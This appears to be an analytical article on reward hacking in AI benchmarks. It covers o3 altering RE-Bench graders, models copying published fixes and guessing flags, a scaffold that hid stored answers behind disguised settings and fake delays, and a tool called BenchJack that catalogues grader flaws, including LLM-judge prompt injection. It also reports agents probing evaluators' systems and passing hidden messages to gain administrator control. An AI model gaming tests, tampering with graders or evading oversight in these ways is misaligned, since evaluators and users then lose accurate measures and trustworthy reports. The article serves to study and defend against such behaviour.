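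The zeros are less certain than the other figures. METR first checked RE-Bench runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the three tasks where it had found an exploit this way. The full reading turned up many more cases, since failed exploits do not produce high scores. For the other three tasks, the zeros mean that METR found no exploits among the high scores. It did not read every run of those tasks, so o3 may have tried exploits that failed.

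Some of the 39 cases are weak examples of interference. More than half of the 39 come from Optimize LLM Foundry, where o3 stored the answer but did not alter the grader. The Rust count includes runs in which o3 looked for an answer file that did not exist. The clearest figure for successful tampering with scoring code comes from OpenAI's summary, which reports 5 cases in the 24 kernel runs.

OpenAI's summary also gives a rate of roughly 1% of all attempts, but the June figures add up to 47 exploits in 1,215 runs, or nearly 4%. METR's later count includes failed attempts, which may explain part of the difference.

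The HCAST exploits were also concentrated in a few parts of the benchmark. In Number List Steganography, a group of related tasks about hiding information in a list of numbers, o3 created a new type of list with an extra field and put the information there. In File Recovery, it ignored the C template it was supposed to build on and wrote its solution in Python. METR did not describe any change to the grader in either case.

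### Telling o3 not to cheat

If o3 had simply misunderstood what METR wanted, a clearer instruction should have helped. METR tested this on Optimize LLM Foundry by adding four different instructions to the original prompt. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3 described a plan to use an exploit in its first response:

- With the original prompt, o3 planned an exploit in 80% of runs.
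- When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the figure was 95%.
- When METR asked it not to cheat, the figure was 80%.
- When METR asked it not to "reward hack", the figure was 70%.
- When METR said that Stanford researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts, the figure was 70%.

The differences between these figures are too small to interpret. With 20 runs, 80% and 70% are only two runs apart. The 95% confidence interval for 16 exploits in 20 runs is about 58% to 92%. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 80% and 70%, METR would have needed nearly 300 runs of each version. There is no good reason to think that asking for intended methods made o3 worse, or that the appeal to medical research made it better.

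The experiment rules out a large improvement from these instructions. If one of them had halved the rate to 40%, the chance of o3 planning an exploit in 14 or more of 20 runs would have been below 1%. METR's conclusion that the instructions had a nearly negligible effect is a little too strong, since a reduction of ten or fifteen percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. But o3 still began most runs by planning to exploit the task, whichever instruction METR used.

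The measurement has other limits. A run that begins with an honest plan can still end in an exploit, and o3 eventually used one in every full run METR did of this task. OpenAI's systems blocked some prompts as possible violations of its usage policy, and METR ran those again. If responses that planned an exploit were blocked more often, the true rates are higher than the reported ones. METR suspected that o3 could tell the Alzheimer's story was contrived, so the result does not show how o3 would behave if it believed the stakes were real.

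### A replication

In December 2025 a participant in a one-week BlueDot research project repeated the test on Optimize LLM Foundry. The participant ran o3 ten times and had another OpenAI model, GPT-5, judge whether each submission did the task properly. GPT-5 classified all ten runs as exploits. In one, o3 wrote that "real training is unnecessary for scoring". This matches METR's 21 out of 21, but all ten runs could also be exploits fairly often if the true rate were somewhat lower, such as 80% or 90%.

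The participant then added a sentence telling o3 that it could not just copy the reference model and had to train its own. This was more specific than any of METR's instructions, but it made no noticeable difference. Ending the prompt with a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification had a much larger effect. With that warning, GPT-5 found exploits in only three of the ten runs. In the other seven, o3 tried plausible ways of speeding up the training.

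If the warning had no effect, a gap as wide as ten against three would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The participant had noticed o3 referring to a "scoreboard" and an "autograder", and guessed that the warning made it treat the task as a contest with enforced rules. That would explain why a threat worked better than a request. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the participant called the effect brittle. The results also depend on a single judge model, GPT-5, whose verdicts the participant checked only lightly. If the warning led o3 to disguise some of its shortcuts, GPT-5 could have missed them.

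The participant worked independently of METR's staff but used a version of the task that METR had adapted for different evaluation software, so any weakness in the task's design probably carried over. The replication adds good evidence that o3 nearly always took a shortcut on this task. It covered only the exploit that left the scoring code unchanged, so it does not measure how often o3 tampered with the grader in the kernel and Rust tasks.

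Later research on other models also suggests that instructions can help. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings, five of them unrelated to coding, and found that telling models not to exploit a specific feature of the setting substantially reduced exploits but did not eliminate them. METR's wordings were mostly general, which may be one reason the wordings had so little effect, but BlueDot's sentence about copying was specific and also failed. How well an instruction works seems to depend on the task and the model as well as the wording.

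### Why RE-Bench had more exploits than HCAST

METR calculated that exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, but the unrounded counts give a ratio of about 41. METR offered three possible explanations, but its data are not enough to determine which are correct.

The first possible explanation is that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. This would make the function easier to exploit and might also give the model the idea of doing so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recorded a run consistent with this explanation, in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. The model read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. But visibility cannot be the whole explanation, since METR recorded no exploits in three RE-Bench tasks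 whose scoring functions were just as visible.

RE-Bench tasks are also harder on average than HCAST tasks, and an agent struggling with a task may have more reason to look for a way around it. If difficulty were the main cause, exploits should be more common among the longer HCAST tasks. METR does not break down its figures by task length.

Finally, METR used different scaffolds for the two sets of tasks. A scaffold that encourages a model to keep improving its score could lead to more exploits than one that lets it submit early. In the replication, o3 used exploits in Optimize LLM Foundry just as consistently when the task ran in different software, which is some evidence against this explanation for that task. Running both sets of tasks with the same scaffold would be a better test.

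The scoring may also matter, because an agent cannot improve on a pass in an HCAST task but can always raise its score on most RE-Bench tasks. An exploit may raise that score much more than another hour of honest work. METR also searched for exploits differently in the two sets. It used a language model to pick out suspicious HCAST runs, and the model may have missed some, so the difference in search methods could account for part of the gap.

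None of these explanations accounts for why o3 would use exploits at all, especially since it could often recognize, when METR asked, that the user would not have wanted it to. METR suspects that training is the cause, as its term "reward hacking" implies. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found support for this in four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model used exploits more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger on coding tasks than on other tasks. Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to exploit them.

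### The task METR did not count

METR left one RE-Bench task, Restricted MLM, out of its totals. In this task, the agent must build a text-prediction model using only a small set of PyTorch operations, which excludes division and exponentiation. In many runs, agents used forbidden operations. The grader often failed to detect them, and the resulting scores could be very high.

METR could not tell whether the models were breaking the rule to gain points or had forgotten it partway through a long task. Either can lead to the same code. The model's explanation of its work might show which happened in some runs, but not if the model never mentions the rule.

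METR excluded these runs because it was asking whether the behaviour looked like a strategy learned in training. For the same reason, it included o3's failed searches for an answer file in the Rust task. If METR had instead counted only runs that gained points by breaking a stated rule, regardless of the model's motive, it would have added runs from Restricted MLM and removed some from the Rust task. The figure of 39 exploits in 128 runs therefore depends on METR's definition as well as on o3's behaviour.

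## How agents and their builders obtain answers or satisfy a weak check

An agent can gain points it has not earned without any change to the scoring code, so protecting that code does not prevent this. The agent can find and submit a published answer, or it can produce work that passes the grader's check without doing the task. The people who build a scaffold can also give the model answers before the run starts.

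### What CAISI found in its own logs

In November 2025 CAISI published the results of a search through evaluation logs it had collected for other purposes. A language-model tool flagged suspicious transcripts, and people checked every successful exploit that CAISI reported. Hamin and Edelman give the share of logs in which a model solved the task through an exploit.

| Benchmark | Exploit | Share of logs |
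|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Removing checks or writing code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashing the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. The agent has to break into a system or examine software to find a secret string, called a flag, and submit it. Competitors and organizers have posted walkthroughs of many of these challenges. In one run, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted what it found. CAISI confirmed three successes of this kind by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by any other model.

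CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software the tasks needed. In two tasks, o3 used that access to read a later version of the task's library, in which the developers had already fixed the bug. In one transcript, o3 wrote that it was downloading the published change for "a lesson".

The other SWE-bench Verified exploits were five successes by o4-mini, including the disabled assertion. o4-mini passed 1.0% of its tasks by satisfying the tests without a proper repair, and CAISI found no such case in the other four models. The table doesn't show this difference because its percentages pool all five models, with 498 runs each.

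CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can attack a server through a known vulnerability. The agent has to cause a specific effect, such as making the server unresponsive, and the grader checks only for that effect, not its cause. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it overwhelmed the server with a stream of random data. The grader recorded a success, although GPT-4o had not used the vulnerability.

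CAISI's version of CVE-Bench has only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks. The 4.8% figure therefore reflects those tasks more than how often models look for exploits in general. Similarly, all of o3's recorded exploits on RE-Bench came from a few tasks.

### Why failed attempts outnumber successes

CAISI calls its percentages lower bounds. People confirmed each success, so few of the reported cases should be false alarms. But the tool could have missed cases, and CAISI searched only for particular strategies, so a strategy nobody thought of might not appear in the table.

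The percentages also leave out failed attempts, which were far more common. CAISI checked Cybench runs from 14 models for guessing. All 14 tried to guess a flag in at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. They combined words and clues from the task description, but no guess succeeded. On CVE-Bench, seven models edited a local copy of the server's code to make it easier to attack. The copy was provided for study, and changing it did not affect the real target.

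On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the tests to change the expected results or skip failing tests. The scoring system restored the test files before grading, so these edits did not raise their scores. o3 also tried to make the tests run against a newer version of the library instead of the code it was supposed to repair, but this failed too.

Some of these attempts are weak evidence of an inclination to cheat. A stuck human competitor might also guess a flag, since a wrong guess carries no penalty. A model that edits the local copy of a server may be experimenting, and CAISI only presumes that it was trying to change the real target. CAISI describes human checks only for the successes, so the counts of failed attempts depend more on the tool's classifications.

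According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure more directly how inclined models are to use exploits. A model cannot solve these tasks honestly, so a pass indicates an exploit. Some leading models used exploits in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often. These rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, where a model can also pass by doing the work.

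### Retrieved repairs on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer and more realistic programming tasks. Its builders also took the tasks from the history of existing projects, so finished solutions to many of the tasks are on the web. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Cursor, which sells an AI coding product, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting to find out how the model had achieved such a score (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). An AI agent built by Cursor read the task and full transcript for each run, without seeing whether the run had passed, and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer. It classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved. Jain does not report any human check of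 these verdicts, so the figure is less certain than CAISI's confirmed cases.

In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the public web and copied it nearly word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's change history, because the copies Cursor gave it included changes made after the bug. The maintainers of SWE-bench had since removed these later changes from their copies, but Cursor's copies were older.

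Cursor then reran the benchmark, deleting the project history before the agent started and blocking internet access except to a list of sites for installing software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

If the model had been unable to solve any of the retrieved 63% itself, its score would have fallen much further, to about 0.37 × 87.1% ≈ 32%. It retrieved roughly 400 solutions but lost only about 100 passes when Cursor closed off the sources, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

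The score of 73.0% is also only an approximate measure of unaided skill. The model may have memorized some of the repairs from its training data, and Cursor describes its network restrictions as a best effort, either of which could make the score too high. The restrictions could also make it too low, because they cut the agent off from ordinary documentation.

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, a post about auditing AI benchmarks, reports that researchers found the model had copied the answer from the project history in 24.4% of its runs. The corrected score was 76.2%, only 5.2 points lower.

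A model can also learn to look up answers during training. Poolside, which develops coding models, saw the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jump by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that the team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way. The model had been searching the project history for the reference solution.

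### Which models retrieved, and whether they should have

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost more than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, falling 20.7 points from 74.7% to 54.0%. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor published scores for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Composer ranked ninth under standard conditions and last under the strict ones.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code. But it also published a result that makes its model look worse, which is some reason to trust the comparison. Jain says Cursor no longer considers the standard SWE-bench Pro score reliable for Composer.

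Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models use these exploits far more often than older ones. The Claude results support this. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on both benchmarks, while Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.1 on Multilingual. OpenAI's GPT models did not show the same increase, and those in Cursor's Multilingual table lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points. Telling a model to keep working without stopping also led to more attempts to use the exploits.

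A model that looks up a fix may not be doing anything wrong. In one Multilingual task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing program, that a user had reported in 2019. The test environment contained a later version of jq without the bug, so the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and looked for the fix. A sensible programmer would do the same, but on a benchmark of past bugs it is still solution contamination. Jain accepts that open access may belong in a test of how well agents use everything around a codebase, as long as the evaluators disclose it when they report the score.

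Other cases are harder to defend because the agents obtained answers that a programmer fixing a real bug would not have. One agent found a copy of the benchmark online, with its hidden tests and reference solutions. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code.

Benchmarks are often available on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. Scale AI, a company whose work includes evaluating models, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. NIST reports that the models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked their access to Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents'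 main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing answer keys.

### When the builder supplies the answer

A model can look up an answer during the run, but a builder can also write the answer into the scaffold in advance, so that even a model that never searches for shortcuts receives it. In 2026, researchers using an audit tool called Meerkat found that some scaffolds, including those of the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2, passed answers to the model.

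Terminal-Bench tests how well agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, and developers can submit their own agents to its public leaderboard. Its organizers call it reward hacking when a model uses a loophole, such as finding a solution online. They use "cheating" only for a submitter who alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information specific to a task. This definition of cheating is narrower than CAISI's or AISI's because it applies only to people.

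The organizers name three agents, including Pilot, from the company QuantFlow. Pilot's setup uploaded the folder of tests for each task, so the agent could see what the grader would check. QuantFlow said it did this by accident while adapting its own testing code for the submission. The organizers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit.

OB-1, from OpenBlock, had solutions stored in its software. The organizers removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologized publicly. The third agent, ForgeCode, starts each task by writing a notes file for itself. In several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, and the organizers changed those runs' scores to zero. Their notice includes no explanation from ForgeCode.

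ForgeCode's case falls between the definitions of cheating and reward hacking. The scaffold created the notes file, but the agent fetched the answer during the run. The organizers list it under cheating but gave it the penalty for reward hacking. The difference matters for judging whether the builder planned it, which the notice does not make clear.

### How OB-1's stored solutions worked

Monk Z published *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (2026), an analysis of OB-1's software, on 13 March 2026, when OB-1 was at the top of the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard. Monk Z had an interest in the result, having built a rival agent that had twice led the leaderboard. But the analysis quotes code from an archived copy of OB-1, and the organizers' finding and OpenBlock's apology support its central claim.

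According to Monk Z, the software included complete records of 48 successful runs, each on a different one of Terminal-Bench 2's 89 tasks. OpenBlock had made the records between 24 February and 6 March, and the entry appeared on the leaderboard on 7 March.

A setting that normally holds the model's name also held a switch and the name of a task, all in disguised form. If the switch was on, the scaffold added a paragraph of instructions to read the record of a successful run first and use it as guidance. For example, in a task to recover a password from a file that an administrator had accidentally deleted, the record contained every step of the recovery and the password itself.

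When the scaffold supplied a record, it also lowered the model's reasoning effort from the highest setting to medium and could make the run last longer. It multiplied the length of the original run by a random number between 0.8 and 1.5, and if the agent finished sooner than that, the scaffold waited. A ten-minute task would then appear to take between eight and fifteen minutes. A comment in the code called this "trajectory time normalization". The delay seems to have had no purpose except to make the run look normal.

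The organizers describe the stored solutions as encrypted, but according to Monk Z, the records were ordinary readable files and only the setting that activated them was disguised. The code does not show how many points OB-1 would have lost without the records, since it had solved each of the 48 tasks at least once and might have solved some of them again.

The software also contained eight guides to subjects that come up in the benchmark. Monk Z considers such guides legitimate if the builder declares them, because many good agents come with specialist knowledge. One guide was a general reference for a programming game that appears in a Terminal-Bench task, and it would help with any problem of that type. Another ranked the exact pieces of code that would get past a particular web filter and recommended one, which comes close to giving the answer. Terminal-Bench's ban on task-specific information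 covers the second guide more clearly than the first.

OpenBlock had broken a rule before, apparently by mistake. In September 2025 it submitted OB-1 to the first version of Terminal-Bench with a 30-minute limit on every task. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, and the change gave the agent extra time on 75 of the 80 tasks. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) says the organizers believed OpenBlock had acted in good faith. OpenBlock resubmitted its results with the correct limits, and OB-1 took first place again.

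### Work that passes a weak check

An agent can pass a task without obtaining the answer if the check covers too little. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found one for 28.5% of them. The sample is small, so even if Rajan chose the tasks at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 42%.

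Rajan also compared the results of 134 submissions to the benchmark. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, models passed those with weak tests about 14 percentage points more often than those with robust tests. This gap does not measure how often models exploited the tests, because weak tests also pass honest but incorrect repairs, and tasks with weak tests may be easier in ways that the ratings miss.

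*Fake Scores, Real Consequences* works through an example from Terminal-Bench. The task is to write part of a financial calculation in C, a language that programmers use when they need speed, so that a Python program can call it. The grader runs three tests:

- The first confirms that a compiled C file exists and contains two functions with the right names.
- The second checks that the Python program gives correct results on small inputs.
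- The third checks that it runs at least 1.2 times as fast as an ordinary Python version.

No test checks that the Python program uses the C functions. An agent can write two C functions that always return zero, never call them, and do the calculation with NumPy, a common Python library for fast arithmetic. NumPy is accurate and quick enough to pass the other two tests. The task was meant to test programming in C, and the agent has hardly written any, although the program would satisfy a user who only wanted the results.

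Weak checks also exist outside programming. WebArena tests whether agents can use websites, and in one task, the agent must find how long a route takes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and received full credit, although the correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent seems to have made a mistake, but an agent that looks for such a gap can exploit it deliberately.

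### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks to test how high an agent could score by exploiting such gaps without attempting the tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that their program scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer.

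The group's later paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes BenchJack, a tool the group applied to ten benchmarks. BenchJack directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first studies the benchmark's code to find where the evaluator handles anything an entrant controls. It then searches for known types of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs the benchmark with it and revises the exploit to raise the score.

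BenchJack's exploits must run through the benchmark's official starting point and use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. These conditions rule out preparing the answers beforehand, as OB-1's builder did. BenchJack still achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of very different tasks, where it scored below 90%.

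BenchJack reported 219 flaws in all. Wang and colleagues sort them into eight classes:

- *Isolation failure*: the agent and the evaluator share an environment, or even a single running program, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
- *Answers shipped with the test*: the agent can reach the reference solution during the run. WebArena, for example, kept the answers to all 812 tasks in a readable file.
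- *Remote code execution into the evaluator*: the evaluator runs or interprets material that the agent has written, which can give the agent control even if the two are on separate machines.
- *LLM-judge prompt injection*: a language model marks the work, and the agent includes text in its answer that tricks this judge into giving a better score.
- *Weak string matching*: the scorer looks for certain words, so an answer that contains them can pass without being right.
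- *Evaluation logic gaps*: the scorer checks something easier than the task itself, as in the C example.
- *Trusting untrusted output*: the evaluator relies on information that the agent can influence, such as a report of which tests passed.
- *Excessive permissions*: the agent has powers it does not need for the task, such as full control of the test machine or unrestricted internet access.

These classes of flaw overlap with CAISI's two categories. Answers shipped with a benchmark lead to solution contamination, while weak string matching and logic gaps allow grader gaming. Isolation failures, remote code execution and misplaced trust are more serious because they can let an agent interfere with the scorer, as o3 did.

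The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how vulnerable the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so one that affects every task can matter more than dozens that each affect one. Some cannot produce points on their own, such as internet access when there is nothing useful to find. The working exploits are stronger evidence than the count because each one produced a score.

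These scores measure how weak the benchmarks are. They do not show that ordinary entrants used the same methods. BenchJack was told to get the highest possible score without doing the work, and it searched the scoring code for a way to do so. An agent in a normal evaluation is told to do the task and may never see how the grader works.

BenchJack's exploit could pass almost every task in SWE-bench Verified. The scoring system restores the test files that models in CAISI's logs tried to edit, but it leaves other files in place, and one of these can change the reported results. Even so, CAISI confirmed only seven successful exploits of any kind in about 2,500 runs on this benchmark. Those runs came from models released in 2025, however, and Cursor's results for Opus 4.8 suggest that newer models may make much more use of the gaps they find.

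## How teams and agents differ as exploiters

The people on a robot team plan ahead, compete for a prize and may meet the same organizers again next year. An AI agent usually finds its exploit partway through a run, and the score has no consequences for it afterwards. The table compares typical cases. Builders who put answers into a scaffold are an exception, because they plan ahead as robot teams do.

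| | Robot team | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The team's members | The model, usually with no person involved |
| When | Often months before the event, during testing | During the run |
| Knowledge of the scorer | The published rules, and sometimes the simulator itself | Anything from the task description alone to the full scoring code |
| Gain | Prize money, equipment, funding and prestige | Nothing directly, although its developer may benefit from a high score |
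| Restraints | Reputation, penalties, disqualification and bans | Its training, its instructions and limits on its access |
| Attempts | A few scored runs, after plenty of practice | As many runs as the evaluator pays for, with many tries inside each run |
| Record | Video, score logs and whatever the team publishes | A transcript of every action, often with the reasoning missing or summarized |

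### Planned and improvised exploits

In the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a team needed crawling software before its robot could crawl. An operator might use it only after a fall, but the team had months of practice in which to consider whether DARPA would accept the tactic. The JPL team had even named its approach "point space".

An agent normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so it has to rediscover a loophole every time. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on data-analysis tasks with built-in shortcuts. The same agent often used the shortcut in some runs of a task and ignored it in others. The researchers describe this as a tendency that varies by chance.

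A team with a working exploit can use it in every run, while an agent's exploits are better described by a rate. Even a low rate can make at least one exploit likely in a large benchmark. If an agent used an exploit in 1% of runs, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one exploit in 498 tasks would be 1 − 0.99^498, or more than 99%.

An agent may also have nobody to ask when a task is broken, whereas a robot team that finds its course impassable can complain to a referee. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no honest solution existed. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

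Agents can sometimes share what they find by leaving each other messages, which gives them some of a team's advantages. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of dangers from advanced AI, describes a case at OpenAI. For more than two months, the company's models exploited an internal software system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control.

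### Rewards and penalties

Suppose an exploit works with probability *s* and is worth *G* to the entrant when it does. Suppose also that the organizers penalize it with probability *q*, at a cost of *L*. On average, the exploit pays if:

*sG* > *qL*

For a robot team, *L* can include future events. Under the *Forms & Score Sheets* (2012) of RoboCup@Home, the household-robot contest, organizers can exclude a team immediately and ban its members for at least a year. The team leader has to sign the form, and the 2024 edition kept the ban. The clause is part of the contest's safety statement, so it may never have applied to a scoring exploit, but it shows how long a penalty can last.

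Reputation also matters to teams. FIRST (2025), which runs robotics competitions for school students, tells teams in its game manual that being proud of how they won is more important than winning.

In most agent evaluations, the agent's *L* is zero. A model loses nothing by guessing a flag, which may be one reason CAISI found so many failed attempts. The model does not receive *G* either, because an evaluation gives no reward. The inequality shows which actions would be worthwhile if the model's goal were the score, and only experiments can show whether the model behaves as if it has that goal.

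Some evidence suggests that models respond to penalties that nobody will impose. In the BlueDot replication, o3 used exploits much less often after a warning about disqualification. Prasad and colleagues saw a similar effect from explicit rules in a small preliminary experiment, in which a Claude agent had a few hours to improve a small language model's benchmark score. The agent cheated in four of five runs without rules against specific kinds of cheating, such as training on the test questions, and in none of four runs with them. The runs differed in length and in the model the agent had to improve, so this is only weak evidence.

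### Paid people on the same tasks

METR comes closest to a direct comparison, because it paid people to attempt the same tasks it gave to models. These people had a financial incentive to score as high as possible, and cheating could have raised their scores. METR knows of only one case in which a person used the kind of exploit it saw in models, whereas it recorded exploits in 39 of o3's 128 RE-Bench runs.

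People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR saw this on rare occasions. METR accepts that people who could use only the cleverer methods might have behaved more like the models. It does not report how many human attempts it checked for exploits, or how closely, so the one known case can't be used to estimate a rate.

Differences in the ability to exploit an evaluation are hard to separate from differences in willingness. A model can take seconds to write code that disables a timer, whereas a person might need several hours to find out how. The person might also worry about losing paid work.

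The robot contests show that people will readily use exploits in the right setting. Many teams had their robots crawl in front of the organizers. METR's participants were doing a paid job, and the exploits METR had in mind included tampering with a grader, which is much harder to defend than having a robot crawl over rubble. People may be more careful than o3 to avoid exploits that aren't permitted, but one count from METR is not enough to establish this.

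### What o3's answers show about intent

After o3 produced one exploit plan, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks where it had used exploits, it reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted.

Unlike earlier programs, o3 could recognize the conflict when METR pointed to it, as the ten answers show. METR gives the example of an earlier program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Rogero describes how it circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. The program had no general knowledge of what a race was, so it could not have known that this was unwanted.

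All ten answers concern the same plan, so they are weak evidence about o3's other exploits. The question might also have prompted o3 to say no, since people rarely ask whether a plan is acceptable unless they have doubts. The affirmative answers on other tasks are some evidence against this. On those tasks, o3 may have misunderstood what METR wanted. METR also suggests that models may see some tasks as a game where unconventional solutions are welcome.

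METR asked its question after o3 had made the plan, so the answers don't show what o3 considered while planning. AISI has more direct evidence from the reasoning that models write as they work. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Often, though, the models wrote nothing about this. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. So models sometimes knowingly break the rules, but AISI's results don't show that they usually do.

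Exploiting an evaluation does not necessarily involve an intention to deceive. METR found that o3 and similar models generally described their exploits openly in their output. The JPL team knew that DARPA intended robots to walk, yet it openly posted a video of its robot crawling. The random delays that people wrote into OB-1's scaffold look much more like concealment.

### Training as a cause

METR suspects that models learn to use exploits during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, often in mathematics and programming. METR thinks its own tasks are more like these problems than like the settings in which developers train models to follow users' wishes. The habit of chasing a score may therefore carry over to METR's tasks more strongly than the habit of doing what the user wants.

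Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested part of this explanation in May 2026. They counted an action as an exploit if it scored well but the developers or users had not intended it. In one of their eight settings, the model works in sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, it works in customer service and must send every customer a link to rate its performance. The exploit rate in that setting is how much more often the model leaves out the link for angry customers than for friendly ones, so a model that omitted it in 30% of angry conversations and 5% of friendly ones would have an exploit rate of 25%.

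In all four pairs that the researchers compared, exploits were more common in the model with more reinforcement learning. The smallest increase, 32%, was between two OLMo models. The one with less reinforcement learning had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained with it, which may be why the gap was small. The next smallest, 56%, was between DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

These increases are relative, averaging 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. A model that started at 10% in both would end up at about 40% in coding and 14% elsewhere. The difference fits METR's explanation, since coding problems are common in this training.

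The comparison is good evidence that this kind of training raises exploit rates, but it does not show how. Training may have rewarded exploits directly, or it may have taught a style of reasoning that tends to lead models to them. The researchers could not distinguish the two without access to the developers' training runs. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested used exploits more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

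Rogero mentions a study by OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research in which o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded when it conflicted with a user's instructions. This tendency grew as training went on. Training methods other than reinforcement learning may also cause this kind of behaviour. Rogero cites a medical system, trained on labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia, that partly relied on recognizing scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients and so did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

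### Shortcuts that an agent can ignore

o3's exploits on RE-Bench targeted the grader. Prasad and colleagues instead put shortcuts in the data that the agent had to analyse. The agent builds a program that makes predictions from a table, and it can check its score on a public test set as often as it likes. The researchers then score the program on a hidden test set that lacks the shortcut.

In one task, every row of the table belongs to a source, such as a particular customer, and the same customers appear in the training data and the public test set. The value to predict has three parts:

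value = part predictable from the customer's features + customer's own constant + random noise

An honest program can learn only the first part. But an agent can look up a customer's values in the training data and predict their average, which includes the constant. The three parts account for about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance. If the values have a standard deviation of 1, an honest program has a typical error of about √(0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.77. Averaging the customer's four training values reduces this to about √(0.2 + 0.2/4) = 0.5. The hidden test set contains only new customers, so the agent can't look up their values.

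In a second task, the training data contains near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the labels are random, so no legitimate method can do better than guessing.

Two language models judged the runs and classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its runs. In the others, its rate was 46.8%. The rate also varied widely by task. It was 82.5% for the customer lookup and 16.3% for the random labels.

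In half the runs, the researchers added a rule against relying on shortcuts such as duplicates or overlapping sources. The average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, although that could be chance. In a smaller test, asking agents to state whether each experiment was valid did not consistently help either.

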